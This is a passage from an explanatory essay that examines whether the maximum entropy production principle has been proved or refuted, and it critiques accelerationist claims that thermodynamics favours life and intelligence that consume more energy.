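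Lorenz offers a different explanation, based on counting. The flow of heat supplies energy to the winds and friction removes it, and the two must balance for the winds to be steady. If only one pattern of flow is possible, this balance fixes the heat flow, which will be at the maximum only by luck. With Lorenz's figures, a smooth pattern with little friction would settle at about 52 watts per square metre and a turbulent one at about 10, while the maximum is at 32. But a real atmosphere can combine many patterns. Lorenz listed combinations of two, using whole numbers of watts per square metre for each, and kept those in which supply and friction nearly balanced. More of these were near the maximum than far from it. On this account, density and rotation determine which patterns are possible, and the atmosphere is usually near the maximum because more of the possible combinations are there.

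Unlike Swenson's law, this account requires no preference for the fastest path, and it applies only to systems with enough different ways to carry heat. It also depends on treating all the listed combinations as equally likely. This is easy to justify for coins, but for winds the answer could change if we counted evenly spaced wind speeds or amounts of friction instead of evenly spaced heat flows. Lorenz again found a peak at the maximum in a second example with three patterns and a different spacing, but describes the choice of spacing as arbitrary. The time an atmosphere spends in each combination depends on how energy passes between its patterns of flow, which the counting leaves out. Lorenz accepts that, fifty years after Paltridge's first model, the principle "has yet to find a secure footing".

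## Has maximum entropy production been proved or refuted?

Paltridge found his principle largely by trial and error, so its successes with climate did not explain why an atmosphere should obey it. A derivation from accepted physics could explain why and show which version of the principle is right. Roderick Dewar made the most influential attempt at one.

### Dewar's derivation

Dewar (2003), in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem*, applied maximum entropy inference to paths. A path here is everything a system's molecules do over a period τ. Dewar fixed two kinds of average: how energy and matter are spread through the system at the start, and how fast they cross its boundary. Using Jaynes's rule and the conservation of energy and matter, he found that the probability of a path is proportional to

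exp(τσ/2k)

apart from a factor that depends on how the path begins and ends. Here σ is the path's average rate of entropy production.

Running a path backwards reverses the sign of σ. A path that produces 10k of entropy is therefore e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. This is a form of the fluctuation theorem, which other researchers had already derived for many systems and tested in the laboratory. The theorem is more precise than the second law, but it compares a process only with its reverse, so it doesn't determine whether a process that produces 20k is more likely than a different one that produces 10k.

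Dewar's formula assigns higher probability to individual paths that produce more entropy, but the number of paths that produce each amount of entropy matters too. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. We should still expect about 60 heads, because vastly more sequences contain about 60 heads than 100.

The flows across the boundary are usually unknown, so Dewar then let them vary and looked for the values that gave the largest number of likely paths. He concluded that these are the flows with the highest entropy production. This conclusion holds only if the number of likely paths grows as entropy production rises.

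### Objections to the derivation

Bruers checked that assumption in a simple model where matter moves at random between sites, and found the opposite. We can see why with a single link, along which one unit moves right or left at each step.

| Chance of moving right | Average flow per step | Path entropy per step | Entropy production per step (in units of k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
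| 75% | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.20 | 2.65 |

Near equilibrium, Bruers derives Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production from Dewar's 2003 argument. A stronger flow produces more entropy but has fewer likely paths, so choosing the flow with the most such paths favours low entropy production.

Dewar published a different derivation in 2005. According to Bruers, its main argument leads to Ziegler's principle, but only near equilibrium. The argument approximates the fluctuations of a flow with a bell curve, which is accurate only close to the average, and then compares each flow with its reverse. If the average flow is 100 units to the right, its reverse is 200 units away from the average. The approximation is accurate for both flows only if the average is close to zero, as it is near equilibrium.

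In an appendix to the 2005 paper, Dewar argues for maximising a system's total entropy production. But Paltridge maximised only the part that came from the unknown flow, so neither of Dewar's papers supports the version backed by the climate evidence.

Paquette (2010), in *Comment on an information theoretic approach*, found a problem at an earlier stage, in the path probabilities. Dewar's constraints concern only how a path starts and the average flow across the boundary. Two paths that match on both get the same probability, even if one fluctuates far more than the other.

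Paquette's counterexample is a small particle in a liquid, whose molecules constantly hit it. Suppose the particle starts at rest, speeds up and comes to rest again. In the standard theory of such motion, the probability of this path contains a factor that shrinks exponentially with the square of the top speed. If the factor is e⁻⁵ for one path, it is e⁻²⁰ for a path of the same shape at twice the speed, so the faster path is about three million times less likely. Dewar's formula makes the two paths equally likely, because the particle has no kinetic energy at the start or end of either. Adding a constant push that keeps the particle out of equilibrium doesn't remove the discrepancy.

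Paquette considers this more serious than the objections of Bruers and of Grinstein and Linsker, who found in 2007 that Dewar used two approximations outside the range where they are valid. Those objections concern how Dewar used the path probabilities. Someone might repair those steps, but they would still have no valid basis if the probabilities themselves were wrong.

Niven (2009), in *Jaynes' MaxEnt, Steady State Flow Systems and the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, applied Jaynes's rule to the flows through each small region of a fluid at one moment, rather than to whole paths. It follows that a steady flow should minimise a quantity that combines entropy production with the spread of the possible flows. To derive maximum entropy production from this, Niven had to assume that the spread does not decrease. That assumption needs separate justification, because in the one-link example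 the spread does decrease as the flow gets stronger.

### A law or a rule of inference?

Dewar had already written in 2003 that when Jaynes's procedure fails, the failure reveals a missing constraint. This makes sense for a rule of inference, as it did with the die, but a law of nature has to rule something out.

Dewar (2009), in *Maximum Entropy Production as an Inference Algorithm*, tentatively suggested that maximum entropy production is a way of translating physical assumptions into predictions, not a physical principle. Dyke and Kleidon (2010), in *The Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, likewise argued that maximum entropy production has predicted so much because it is an effective inference procedure.

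On this reading, a climate scientist who maximises entropy production is making a good guess from little data. Sunlight, friction and the planet's rotation determine the winds, and the principle adds no force of its own. Wissner-Gross and Freer need a stronger claim for causal entropic forces, because they start from a bias in how matter behaves.

Seleznev and Martyushev reject the reading of maximum entropy production as a method of inference. In *Fluctuations, Trajectory Entropy, and Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production* (2011), they object that no failed prediction could refute Jaynes's method, because its user can change the constraints, or even the formula for entropy, until the answer fits. They also solved a simple problem about an isolated system slightly out of equilibrium, first by maximising the entropy of its paths and then by following Ziegler's procedure. Both methods gave the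 same law for the system's flows, but Seleznev and Martyushev concluded that the methods are separate and that neither follows from the other.

Seleznev and Martyushev regard the principle as a generalisation from experiments, much like the second law, and argue that only experiments on simple, well-understood systems can refute it. They don't accept mathematical models as tests, and they consider climates and living things too complex to confirm or refute the principle. Excluding climates would rule out failures such as the one on Venus as evidence against the principle, but it would also rule out the results for Earth, Mars and Titan, which are the most detailed evidence for it.

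### Ziegler's principle far from equilibrium

Ziegler's version is easier to check than the others because it makes a definite claim about the law connecting flows to forces, and close to equilibrium that claim is correct. A temperature difference can drive an electric current as well as heat, and a voltage can drive heat as well as a current. Lars Onsager showed in 1931 that, in suitable units, these two cross-effects are equally strong. *Fact-Checking Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production Principle beyond the Linear Regime* (Polettini, 2013) proves that any mismatch between them would lower entropy production if the forces stayed the same. In the simplest case, with two forces of size 1 and two resistances of size 1, entropy production is 2/(1 + w²), where w is the mismatch, so it falls from 2 when the effects are equal to 1.6 when w is 0.5.

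Polettini gives examples where the principle fails farther from equilibrium. Suppose water flows smoothly through one pipe and turbulently through a second, unconnected pipe. The first pipe loses pressure in proportion to its flow, and the second in proportion to the square of its flow. In suitable units, a flow of 1 in each pipe causes a pressure loss of 1 in each. Ziegler's principle instead gives 0.8 for the first pipe and 1.2 for the second. Under the principle, the pressure loss in each pipe also depends on the flow in the other.

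Polettini's main counterexample is a system that hops at random among three states. Every hop has the same rate, so the states are equally probable at equilibrium. The force between two states is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose that state 1 is 50% more probable than at equilibrium, state 2 is 50% less probable and state 3 is unchanged. The force from 1 to 2 is then ln 3 and the force from 3 to 2 is ln 2, so the first is 1.58 times the second. The table compares this ratio with the one that Ziegler's principle gives for the same currents.

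| Change in the probabilities of states 1 and 2 | Actual ratio of forces | Ratio from Ziegler's principle |
|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 1.58 | 1.44 |
| ±10% | 1.90 | 1.86 |
| Close to zero | 2 | 2 |

Polettini argues that even where the principle holds, it doesn't describe a system moving toward higher entropy production. If we connect a battery to a network of resistors, charge may at first build up at the junctions. The currents then adjust until as much charge leaves each junction as enters it. The battery's voltage and the resistances stay fixed, and entropy production falls to its steady value, as the minimum principle predicts. Ziegler's principle concerns the law that the currents obey, which doesn't change while they settle.

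Polettini also mentions that when a system's next step depends only on its present state, its path probabilities maximise path entropy under suitable constraints. But this path entropy is unrelated to entropy production.

### Can a counterexample count?

Martyushev and Seleznev (2013) reply in *The restrictions of the Maximum Entropy Production Principle* that all the published counterexamples, including Polettini's, fall outside the principle's scope. In their account, Ziegler's principle determines only the law between flows and forces. The principle applies to matter in which each small region is close to equilibrium, even if the whole is not. It also requires that entropy production be a known function of the flows and that each set of forces correspond to exactly one set of flows.

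The processes must also influence one another. Martyushev and Seleznev call such processes "complex". If entropy production splits into parts that depend on different flows, they call the processes "compound", and the principle doesn't apply.

This fairly answers the example of the pipes, which are clearly compound, and Ziegler had stated the condition himself. The three-state system is harder to dismiss, because both of its currents affect both of its forces. Martyushev and Seleznev don't discuss it in detail. In a footnote that cites Polettini, they complain that critics forget that entropy production can't be negative. But each link in the three-state system contributes (p − q) ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities of the two states, which is never negative. They could still object that three states are too few to count as matter with a local temperature.

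Martyushev and Seleznev propose a test in which we take a complex system that is about to switch from one pattern of behaviour to another and measure the entropy production of each pattern. If the pattern with the lowest entropy production were the most probable, this would refute their generalised form of the principle.

The test is good if we can tell in advance which systems are complex. But Martyushev and Seleznev describe complex systems as having properties that are difficult, perhaps impossible, to deduce from their parts. They reject certain models of chemical reactions as counterexamples because anyone who knows the rates of the individual reactions can calculate the result. So a system that we understand well enough to be sure of a violation might be disqualified because we understand it. The condition also excludes the two parallel resistors from earlier, where the principle gave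 the right currents, so it doesn't identify where the principle works.

They accept that the principle is only a working hypothesis when flows are not proportional to forces. They also suggest that Paltridge's method might succeed if the flows in his climate model are nearly proportional to the forces, because maximising the planet's total could then amount to applying Ziegler's principle in each place. But Ziegler's principle requires a known formula for dissipation, and Paltridge had none for the winds.

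### Entropy production on a network

Ray and Boyd (2025), in *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production*, tested both the maximum and the minimum principle on networks of states. A system hops at random from state to state, at rates that depend only on where it is now. Its entropy production, in units of k, is

σ = Σ p(s) R(s→s′) ln [p(s) R(s→s′) / p(s′) R(s′→s)]

where p(s) is the probability of state s and R(s→s′) is the rate of hopping from s to s′. The sum covers every link in both directions. For a single link it comes to (a − b) ln(a/b), where a and b are the average numbers of hops per second each way. If there are three hops one way for each hop back, the link produces 2 ln 3, or about 2.2k, each second. If the traffic is equal in both directions, it produces nothing.

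Now suppose one state has zero probability but the system can hop into it from another state. Then b is zero for that link and the formula gives infinity, so entropy production is at its maximum when at least one state is empty. But the empty state starts to fill at once, and probabilities don't change in a steady state, so a steady state can't have maximum entropy production.

The minimum principle also fails, though by less. Ray and Boyd's simplest example is a cycle of three states, A, B and C. The system loses energy when it hops from A to B and from B to C, and an outside energy source, like the fuel molecule ATP in a cell, drives it from C back to A. In the table, each forward hop has a rate of one per second. The first two hops each release kT of heat, and the driven hop releases 4kT.

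| Distribution | A | B | C | Entropy production (k per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is empty | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | Infinite |
| All states equally likely | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.73 |
| Steady state | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 1.53 |
| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 1.42 |

The steady state is the minimum only if the system produces entropy at the same rate whichever state it is in. In this example, that happens at equilibrium or when all three hops release the same heat.

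Ray and Boyd then generated random networks of different sizes, some with several hundred states or more, with a link between every pair of states. Results varied widely among the small networks. With 729 states, the steady state typically produced about 5% more entropy than the minimum, whereas a randomly chosen distribution produced about twice the minimum. The trend held when they removed 90% of the links, as long as the number of links per state still grew with the size of the network.

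When each state had only about four links regardless of network size, larger networks instead moved away from the minimum, and the relative gap grew by orders of magnitude. A single slow state has a similar effect. If every hop into or out of one state becomes a thousand times rarer, the system could produce very little entropy by staying there. But the slowdown affects arrivals and departures equally, so the system is about as likely to be in that state as before, and the rest of the network goes on producing entropy.

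Ray and Boyd acknowledge that these results depend on how they drew their random networks. A molecule in a cell usually turns directly into only a few others, at very different rates, so the sparse networks may represent living matter better. Some researchers define the maximum differently, comparing only the few stable states that a system can settle into. Ray and Boyd cite work of this kind which found that the state producing the most entropy is favoured, and other work which found that the state producing the least is the most stable.

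Ray and Boyd also point out that minimising dissipation is mathematically equivalent to learning in several settings. So if physics does connect intelligence with entropy production, the connection could be the opposite of the one Wissner-Gross and Freer assume. But Ray and Boyd don't conclude that matter generally learns spontaneously, because their networks don't always minimise entropy production.

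### Whose entropy?

Advocates of the maximum principle also have to specify where entropy production is at a maximum. In the series circuit that illustrated Paltridge's version, maximising the heat in one part gave a different answer from maximising the total heat. The table shows how a similar circuit, with a 10-volt supply and an internal resistance of 5 ohms, behaves as its load changes.

| Load (ohms) | Current (amperes) | Heat in load (watts) | Heat in supply (watts) | Total heat (watts) |
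|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 16 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

As the load's resistance falls, the heat in the load peaks at 5 ohms, while the total heat in the circuit keeps rising. If the resistance falls from 5 ohms to 1.25, one researcher could correctly report that entropy production rose by 60%, counting the whole circuit, and another that it fell by 36%, counting only the load.

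In *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026) built a circuit like this with a load that assembles itself. They suspended silver flakes in alcohol in a glass vial and applied a voltage between two electrodes 6 millimetres apart. At first the liquid hardly conducted. The electric field then drew the flakes into chains, and when a chain joined the electrodes, the resistance of the vial dropped by about two orders of magnitude. A large resistor in series limited the current, like the internal resistance in the table.

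Their main experiment connected two such vials in parallel behind one resistor. In 14 of 15 runs, only one vial ended up with a conducting chain. In a typical run at 80 volts, the current in one vial jumped after about 20 seconds, and the current in the other dropped almost to zero and stayed there. Sometimes the chain broke and the other vial began conducting instead. At 300 volts, both vials conducted, carrying 54% and 44% of the maximum current the resistor allowed.

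Han and colleagues explain this with ordinary circuit theory. The vials always have the same voltage across them. Once one vial conducts well, nearly all the supply's voltage falls across the resistor, and too little remains to build a chain in the other vial. The competition therefore depends on the shared resistor. If each vial had its own resistor and the supply held its voltage, a chain in one would not stop a chain from forming in the other.

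The final current averaged 97.6% of the maximum, so the circuit as a whole produced entropy at nearly the highest possible rate. The vials alone produced only about 9% of the most they could have. Han and colleagues recognise that any maximum principle must therefore specify which entropy it concerns. They also worry about circular reasoning, since one can always choose constraints that make whatever happens the maximum. They used a circuit because they could calculate its maximum before the experiment.

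This is the kind of simple experiment that Seleznev and Martyushev asked for, but it's weak evidence for a law. Anything that conducts much better than the resistor, such as a piece of wire, would bring the total close to the maximum. A second chain as good as the first would have raised the current from 97.6% to about 98.8% of the maximum, but one usually didn't form. Han and colleagues therefore think the results favour Swenson's version, in which a system takes the fastest path at each moment, over the version in which it ends up in the state with the most entropy production.

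But the experiment doesn't show whether the system favors the path that produces the most entropy or the one that forms first. The two vials were as alike as possible, and Han and colleagues say that the winner was the one whose chain formed first. To test this, we could pair a suspension that forms a poor chain quickly with one that forms a good chain slowly. If the poor chain still won, forming first would matter more than producing entropy.

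Speed also mattered in the single-vial experiments. Below about 40 volts, the silver flakes formed no chain, although a chain would have greatly increased entropy production, and they eventually sank to the bottom. With silver nanowires, the time needed to form a chain was roughly proportional to the voltage raised to the power −6.5, so halving the voltage would make it about 90 times longer.

### Where the principle stands

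Physicists still use the principle in very different ways. *Kinetics of Bose-Einstein condensation of magnons in Yttrium Iron Garnet films* (2025), a study of magnetic waves in a thin film, uses it to choose two temperatures and two energy thresholds that conservation laws don't determine. To justify maximising entropy production, the paper cites research that supports the minimum principle. *External Entropy Production and Human Evolution toward Multi-body Life* (2026) treats the maximum principle as experimentally verified and builds a theory of evolution on it. Han and colleagues extend it to the future of civilisation.

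The proof covers much less than these uses require. Ziegler's principle holds near equilibrium, where it amounts to Onsager's relations, but Polettini's three-state system convincingly shows that it can fail farther from equilibrium without extra conditions. Paltridge's method is still useful for estimating some unknown flows, but there is no accepted explanation of when it will work. Nobody has derived Swenson's law from accepted physics or tested it in a way that distinguishes the fastest path from the first one to form. Wissner-Gross and Freer begin from a bias toward maximum entropy production that is meant to apply to systems away from equilibrium in general, but there is still no proof for such systems in general.

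## Does thermodynamics favour life and intelligence that capture more energy?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement whose members want technology, including artificial intelligence, to advance faster. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a blog post under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, argues for this from physics, claiming that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to entropy. On this view, life copies itself because more copies consume free energy faster. Intelligence continues the process by helping living things find patterns that lead to more resources, and markets and civilisations continue it on a larger scale. The post urges people to follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

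A related argument that has circulated online holds that AI will displace humans because software can copy itself faster than people can have children. It starts from the second law and adds the assumption that the universe moves toward maximum entropy by the best available route. Living things create order in one place and more entropy elsewhere, so, the argument goes, the universe should favour whatever spreads fastest.

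The equations offered for this argument treat living things as losing entropy when heat flows into them, but a body that takes in heat gains entropy. Living things keep their own entropy low by giving off more entropy than they take in. The Earth also gives off more entropy than it receives. It absorbs light from the Sun's surface, which is at about 5,800 kelvin, and radiates heat to space at about 255 kelvin. If we divide heat by temperature, 100 joules of sunlight brings in roughly 0.02 joules per kelvin of entropy, and radiating 100 joules to space removes roughly 0.4.

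The conclusion doesn't follow even when the equations are corrected. The second law doesn't determine how fast entropy increases, so the argument depends on the assumption about the best available route, which is close to Swenson's unproved law. The accelerationist argument instead cites Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation.

### A process and its reverse

England's theory builds on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Suppose we film every molecule of a system while some outside force, such as a changing electric field, acts on it. The relation compares the probability of what we filmed with the probability of the same film running backwards, with the outside force also running backwards:

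P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q/kT)

Q is the heat the system releases into its surroundings, which stay at temperature T. A process that releases 3kT of heat is about 20 times as likely as its reverse. If a rolling ball loses one joule of motion as heat at 300 kelvin, that ratio is e^(2.4 × 10²⁰), so we never see the floor's molecules set a ball rolling again. The relation holds however hard the outside force drives the system.

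This relation, like the similar one Dewar derived, compares a process only with its reverse. A ball balanced on a ridge might roll left into a deep valley or right into a shallow one. Rolling left releases more heat and is harder to undo, but the ball's direction depends on which way it is nudged. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) raises this objection to dissipative adaptation.

### Comparing two outcomes

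To compare different outcomes, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, applied Crooks's relation to each outcome and divided one result by the other. The published version of *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2016) presents the result as a generalisation of free energy. For a system that starts in state A and might end in B or C, we can write it as

ln [P(A→B) / P(A→C)] = −(E_B − E_C)/kT + ln(R_B/R_C) + (w_B − w_C) − (φ_B − φ_C)

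A positive total means that B is more likely.

E is the energy of the end state. If nothing drives the system and we wait long enough, only this term remains. A state with 3kT less energy than another is then about 20 times as common.

R is the probability of returning to A in the same amount of time, with all motions and the outside force reversed. An outcome is more likely when it is easier to undo, because lowering a barrier between two states speeds up travel in both directions. R therefore partly measures how easily the system could reach the outcome from A.

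The quantity w is the average work, in units of kT, that the outside force does on the way to the end state and that the system then dissipates. It depends on how the system is arranged. Someone pushing a swing does much more work on it when the pushes match its natural rhythm, and a cluster of molecules likewise absorbs more energy from light that matches one of its natural frequencies.

φ corrects for unreliable dissipation. Suppose one route to B always dissipates 5kT, while another dissipates nothing half the time and 10kT the other half. Both average 5kT, but the formula averages exp(−w), which gives most of the weight to the cases with little dissipation. For the unreliable route, φ is 4.3, so the advantage shrinks from 5 to 0.7.

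The table compares B with an alternative C that dissipates nothing. In each row, B dissipates 5kT on average.

| Other differences between B and C | Total | Odds of B against C |
|---|---|---|
| None | +5 | 148 to 1 |
| B has 8kT more energy | −3 | 1 to 20 |
| Return from B is 22,000 times less likely | −5 | 1 to 148 |
| B's dissipation is 0 or 10kT, with equal chances | +0.7 | 2 to 1 |

The accelerationist claim of an exponential advantage is based only on the first row. The return probability is also hard to hold fixed while dissipation changes, because Crooks's relation links the two. Suppose B and C are equally likely, but the path to B releases 2kT and the path to C releases 12kT. The path to C is then about 22,000 times less likely to run backwards than the path to B. The dissipation term favours C by 10 and the reversal term favours B by 10, so the extra heat makes no difference to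 which outcome occurs.

Perunov and colleagues modelled a particle in the middle of three places in a row, with an energy barrier on each side. The particle is equally likely to hop back to the middle from either side. The energies of the left place and left barrier rise and fall together, while those on the right stay fixed. If the barriers average 10kT and the left energies move up and down by 5kT, the particle hops left about 27 times as often as right. It usually hops left when the left barrier is low. The left place is also low then, so the hop releases about 5kT of heat.

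Here the particle tends to move in the direction that dissipates more energy. But if we make the left barrier 5kT higher throughout the cycle, the particle goes right more than five times as often, even though a hop to the left still releases about 5kT. Perunov and colleagues describe their example as contrived and note that a driven system can produce much of its heat by cycling through the same states.

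They acknowledge that the full formula is hard to use. Calculating the return probabilities requires knowing the rates of all the changes the system could undergo, and anyone who knew those rates could simulate the system instead. The exact average of exp(−w) also depends heavily on extremely rare events. To reduce this problem, they restrict the formula to likely paths, but they still need the probabilities of those paths in reverse.

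### From a formula to adaptation

England hypothesises that a large collection of particles has so many possible arrangements that many will have similar energies and be about equally easy to reach. Among these, the likely outcomes should be the ones that reliably absorbed and dissipated a lot of work while forming. Energy from an outside force carries the system over a barrier that it would rarely cross through ordinary molecular motion. If the system then loses that energy as heat, it can't use it to go back. As these changes accumulate, the system comes to look adapted to its surroundings, even though nothing in it reproduces.

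This is a plausibility argument, and England presented it as one. In 2015 he called the idea of many equally accessible states a speculative hypothesis that researchers would have to test in particular systems. He also warned that a system that has absorbed work in the past won't necessarily be able to keep absorbing it. For example, a singer's note can shatter a wine glass because the glass resonates with it, but the broken pieces no longer resonate with that note. So dissipation need not keep rising over time, and near equilibrium England's account agrees with Prigogine's minimum principle.

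Some simulations and experiments fit the hypothesis. Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, simulated a mixture of reacting particles under a rhythmic force. The mixture developed a resonance at the frequency of the force, and when the researchers chose a different frequency, the resonance appeared at that one instead. Perunov and colleagues point to a similar result with silver particles, which clumped under laser light into shapes whose natural frequency moved toward that of the light. In another experiment, chemists shook a solution in which small molecules stack into fibres. The shaking broke the fibres, creating more ends for them to grow from, which helped a type of fibre that normally grows slowly but breaks more easily.

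The results for quantum systems are mixed. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) found that in a simple model, the best-adapted state was the one that had absorbed the most work and then released the most heat. But *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) describes driven systems that can either seek or avoid energy.

I think these results show that dissipative adaptation occurs in some driven systems, but they don't show that it usually outweighs the other terms. The accelerationist argument also requires structures that seek out energy they aren't already receiving, which is very different from resonating with a laser.

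### Trees, planets and black holes

It is hard to predict life on a planet from dissipation alone, without working out the chemistry, because sunlight that falls on dark soil turns into heat whether or not a tree grows there. A tree stores a small part of the energy in wood and sugar, and releases it when it burns the sugar or when the wood rots. The tree may slightly raise or lower total entropy production, depending on whether its leaves are darker than the soil. Mercury is smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun, so it intercepts about as much sunlight, and it turns most of that sunlight into heat without any life.

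A defender of the general principle could answer that we are looking at the wrong system, and that in a pond, or among a few molecules on a mineral surface, capturing energy might well determine which structures form. That is possible, and England's formula would apply. But we would still have to work out which molecules and barriers make it true, and the general principle was supposed to make that chemistry unnecessary.

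Extending the argument to the whole universe is harder to defend. England's derivation applies to systems that receive work from an outside source and can pass heat to surroundings at a fixed temperature. As far as we know, the universe has no outside source of work.

Nor do living things produce much of the universe's entropy. A black hole has an entropy proportional to the square of its mass, about 1.45 × 10⁵⁴ joules per kelvin for one with the mass of the Sun. Two black holes of three solar masses each have 9 + 9 = 18 times this amount. If they merge into one of six solar masses, it has 36 times this amount, so the merger creates about 2.6 × 10⁵⁵ joules per kelvin. (This ignores the mass lost as gravitational waves and any spin, which would lower the figure somewhat.)

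A civilisation that captured all the starlight in a galaxy like ours would collect about 10³⁷ watts. If it released that energy as heat at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, it would produce about 3.7 × 10³⁶ joules per kelvin of entropy each second. At that rate, it would need roughly 220 billion years, about 16 times the present age of the universe, to match the entropy produced by that merger. If the civilisation moved one of the black holes aside to protect an inhabited planet, it would prevent more entropy than it had ever produced.

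If physics favoured futures only by how much entropy they contain, it would favour black holes far more than intelligence. An accelerationist could reply that black holes can rarely form, and that life produces entropy fastest among the processes that are available. But the claim then depends on which processes are possible at a given place and time, and total entropy no longer predicts the outcome.

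The fact that something tends to happen also doesn't mean people should promote it. Diseases spread by natural processes, for example, and doctors don't help them spread. The tendency also wouldn't need a movement to support it if it were as strong as the post claims.

### The cost of making a copy

Self-replication looks like a better case for the accelerationist argument, because a population that keeps copying itself can consume energy at an exponentially growing rate. In 2013 England derived a minimum for the entropy that a self-replicating system must produce when it makes one copy:

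entropy produced (in units of k) ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here g is the rate at which each individual makes copies and δ is the rate at which each copy turns back into the exact ingredients it came from. If copying is a thousand times faster than this kind of decay, making each copy must produce at least 6.9k of entropy.

Even if the bound were correct, it wouldn't show that physics favours replicators that dissipate more. The fact that copying requires a minimum amount of dissipation doesn't imply that a replicator benefits from exceeding it. Doubling the growth rate also raises that minimum by only 0.69k.

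Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the bound doesn't have its usual meaning. When there are n replicators, the same reasoning gives a minimum entropy production of ln(g/δ) + ln n, in units of k, for making another from its ingredients. In the example above, this is 6.9k for one replicator and 20.7k for a million. The minimum rises without limit as n grows, but the entropy produced by making one molecule from its ingredients is fixed and finite, apart from the effect of crowding more copies into the same solution, which Kolchinsky accounts for separately. This contradiction means that a replicator can't both grow and turn back into its ingredients at fixed rates per individual.

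A second argument concerns the first replicator. If a replicator can fall apart into its ingredients without help, those ingredients must also be able to assemble into a replicator without help. Kolchinsky shows that England's assumptions would make this spontaneous assembly at least as fast as copying. But then an existing replicator would make no difference to how quickly new ones appeared, so it wouldn't really be a replicator.

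Real replicators avoid the contradiction because they usually decay into something else. Water can break down RNA, a molecule related to DNA, by cutting its chain. This is a different reaction from the reverse of copying, and the two can have any relative speed. England estimated that water takes about four years to break each link. Experimenters have seen the reverse of copying remove a link in about a minute when the solution contains enough of one by-product of copying. A bound that uses the slower kind of decay can therefore fail.

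For bacteria, the bound holds but is too low to be informative. *E. coli* cells die at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per generation, which gives a minimum entropy production of 7.6k for each division. England estimates that a division produces 3.3 × 10¹¹ k, more than 40 billion times as much. The minimum is even less than the roughly 20k produced by splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel. Kolchinsky accepts the general physics that England used and objects only to this application of it. The objection does not affect the formula for comparing two outcomes, but it removes a result that seemed to tie the success of living things directly to dissipation.

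### When more dissipation makes things worse

Life needs some dissipation, since a cell at equilibrium is dead, but that doesn't mean more is better. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, split the rate of each molecular change into two parts. One part depends on direction and determines how much entropy a step produces. The other is the same in both directions and measures how easily the step happens. If a reaction runs forward three times a second and backward once a second, making both ten times faster leaves the entropy per forward step at k ln 3, or about 1.1k, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The behaviour of the whole system can still change, because this reaction is now faster relative to the others it competes with.

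One of their examples is kinesin, a protein that pulls cargo along fibres in a cell. In a model fitted to experimental data, they raised the concentration of ATP from 1 to 10 millimolar. The motor's energy dissipation rose throughout this range, but its efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar. They also simulated a chemical clock that might keep a daily rhythm. Its cycles were most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation and became less regular at higher rates. A model of how cells adjust to a constant stimulus gave a similar result.

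Each of these models covers a single function, and an organism with an efficient motor isn't always successful. They are still good counterexamples to the idea that living things work better the more energy they dissipate.

Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation*, argues that using energy efficiently could explain intelligence better than consuming more of it does. The argument uses an earlier result that a system responding to a changing environment dissipates at least kT ln 2 for each bit it stores about its surroundings that doesn't help predict what comes next. If it stores three bits and only one is useful for prediction, it dissipates at least 1.4kT. An efficient system must therefore store little information that doesn't help it predict.

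On this account, simple structures such as flames and convection currents feed on large energy differences. Later structures feed on what the earlier ones leave behind, as animals feed on plants. Each level has less energy to spare, so only efficient structures can survive, and efficiency requires prediction. Ueltzhöffer still holds that the second law favours having such structures at each level over having none. This relies on structures forming once a route to higher entropy exists, but that can take a very long time, just as a battery can stay charged for years even though discharging would raise entropy. Ueltzhöffer proposes conditions for a simulation that could test the idea but doesn't run one.

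In *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics*, Sawada, Daigaku and Toma (2025) take the opposite side and describe the development of life, from its origin to human society, as a rise in entropy production. In their model of early life, chains of molecules help copy one another, and above a critical concentration, both the number of chains and the entropy production grow exponentially. They explain organisms with very little metabolic activity as life in conditions that are no longer far from equilibrium. But they define "far from equilibrium" as the conditions in which an energy-dissipating structure is stable. With this definition, such organisms can always count as outside the principle, so they can't be evidence against the principle.

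### The maximum power principle

Natural selection could also favour organisms that capture more energy, even if physics itself has no preference for dissipation. *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* recounts how Ludwig Boltzmann wrote in 1886 that living things struggle for the low entropy available when energy flows from the hot Sun to the cold Earth, rather than for raw materials or heat, which he thought were plentiful. In 1922 the mathematician and biologist Alfred Lotka turned this into a principle about evolution. Organisms that capture more available energy and use it to survive and reproduce should leave more descendants, so natural selection should increase the flow of energy through the living world as long as some matter and available energy remain unused.

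(Power here means energy per second, not the ability to bring about outcomes.)

The ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton later proposed that, under the right conditions, many systems survive by maximising their useful power output. This differs from maximising efficiency or entropy production. In the 10-volt circuit from earlier, the 45-ohm load was the most efficient and a load with no resistance gave the most total heat, but the 5-ohm load received the most power. Their maximum power principle predicts that competition leads systems toward the middle case, like the 5-ohm load.

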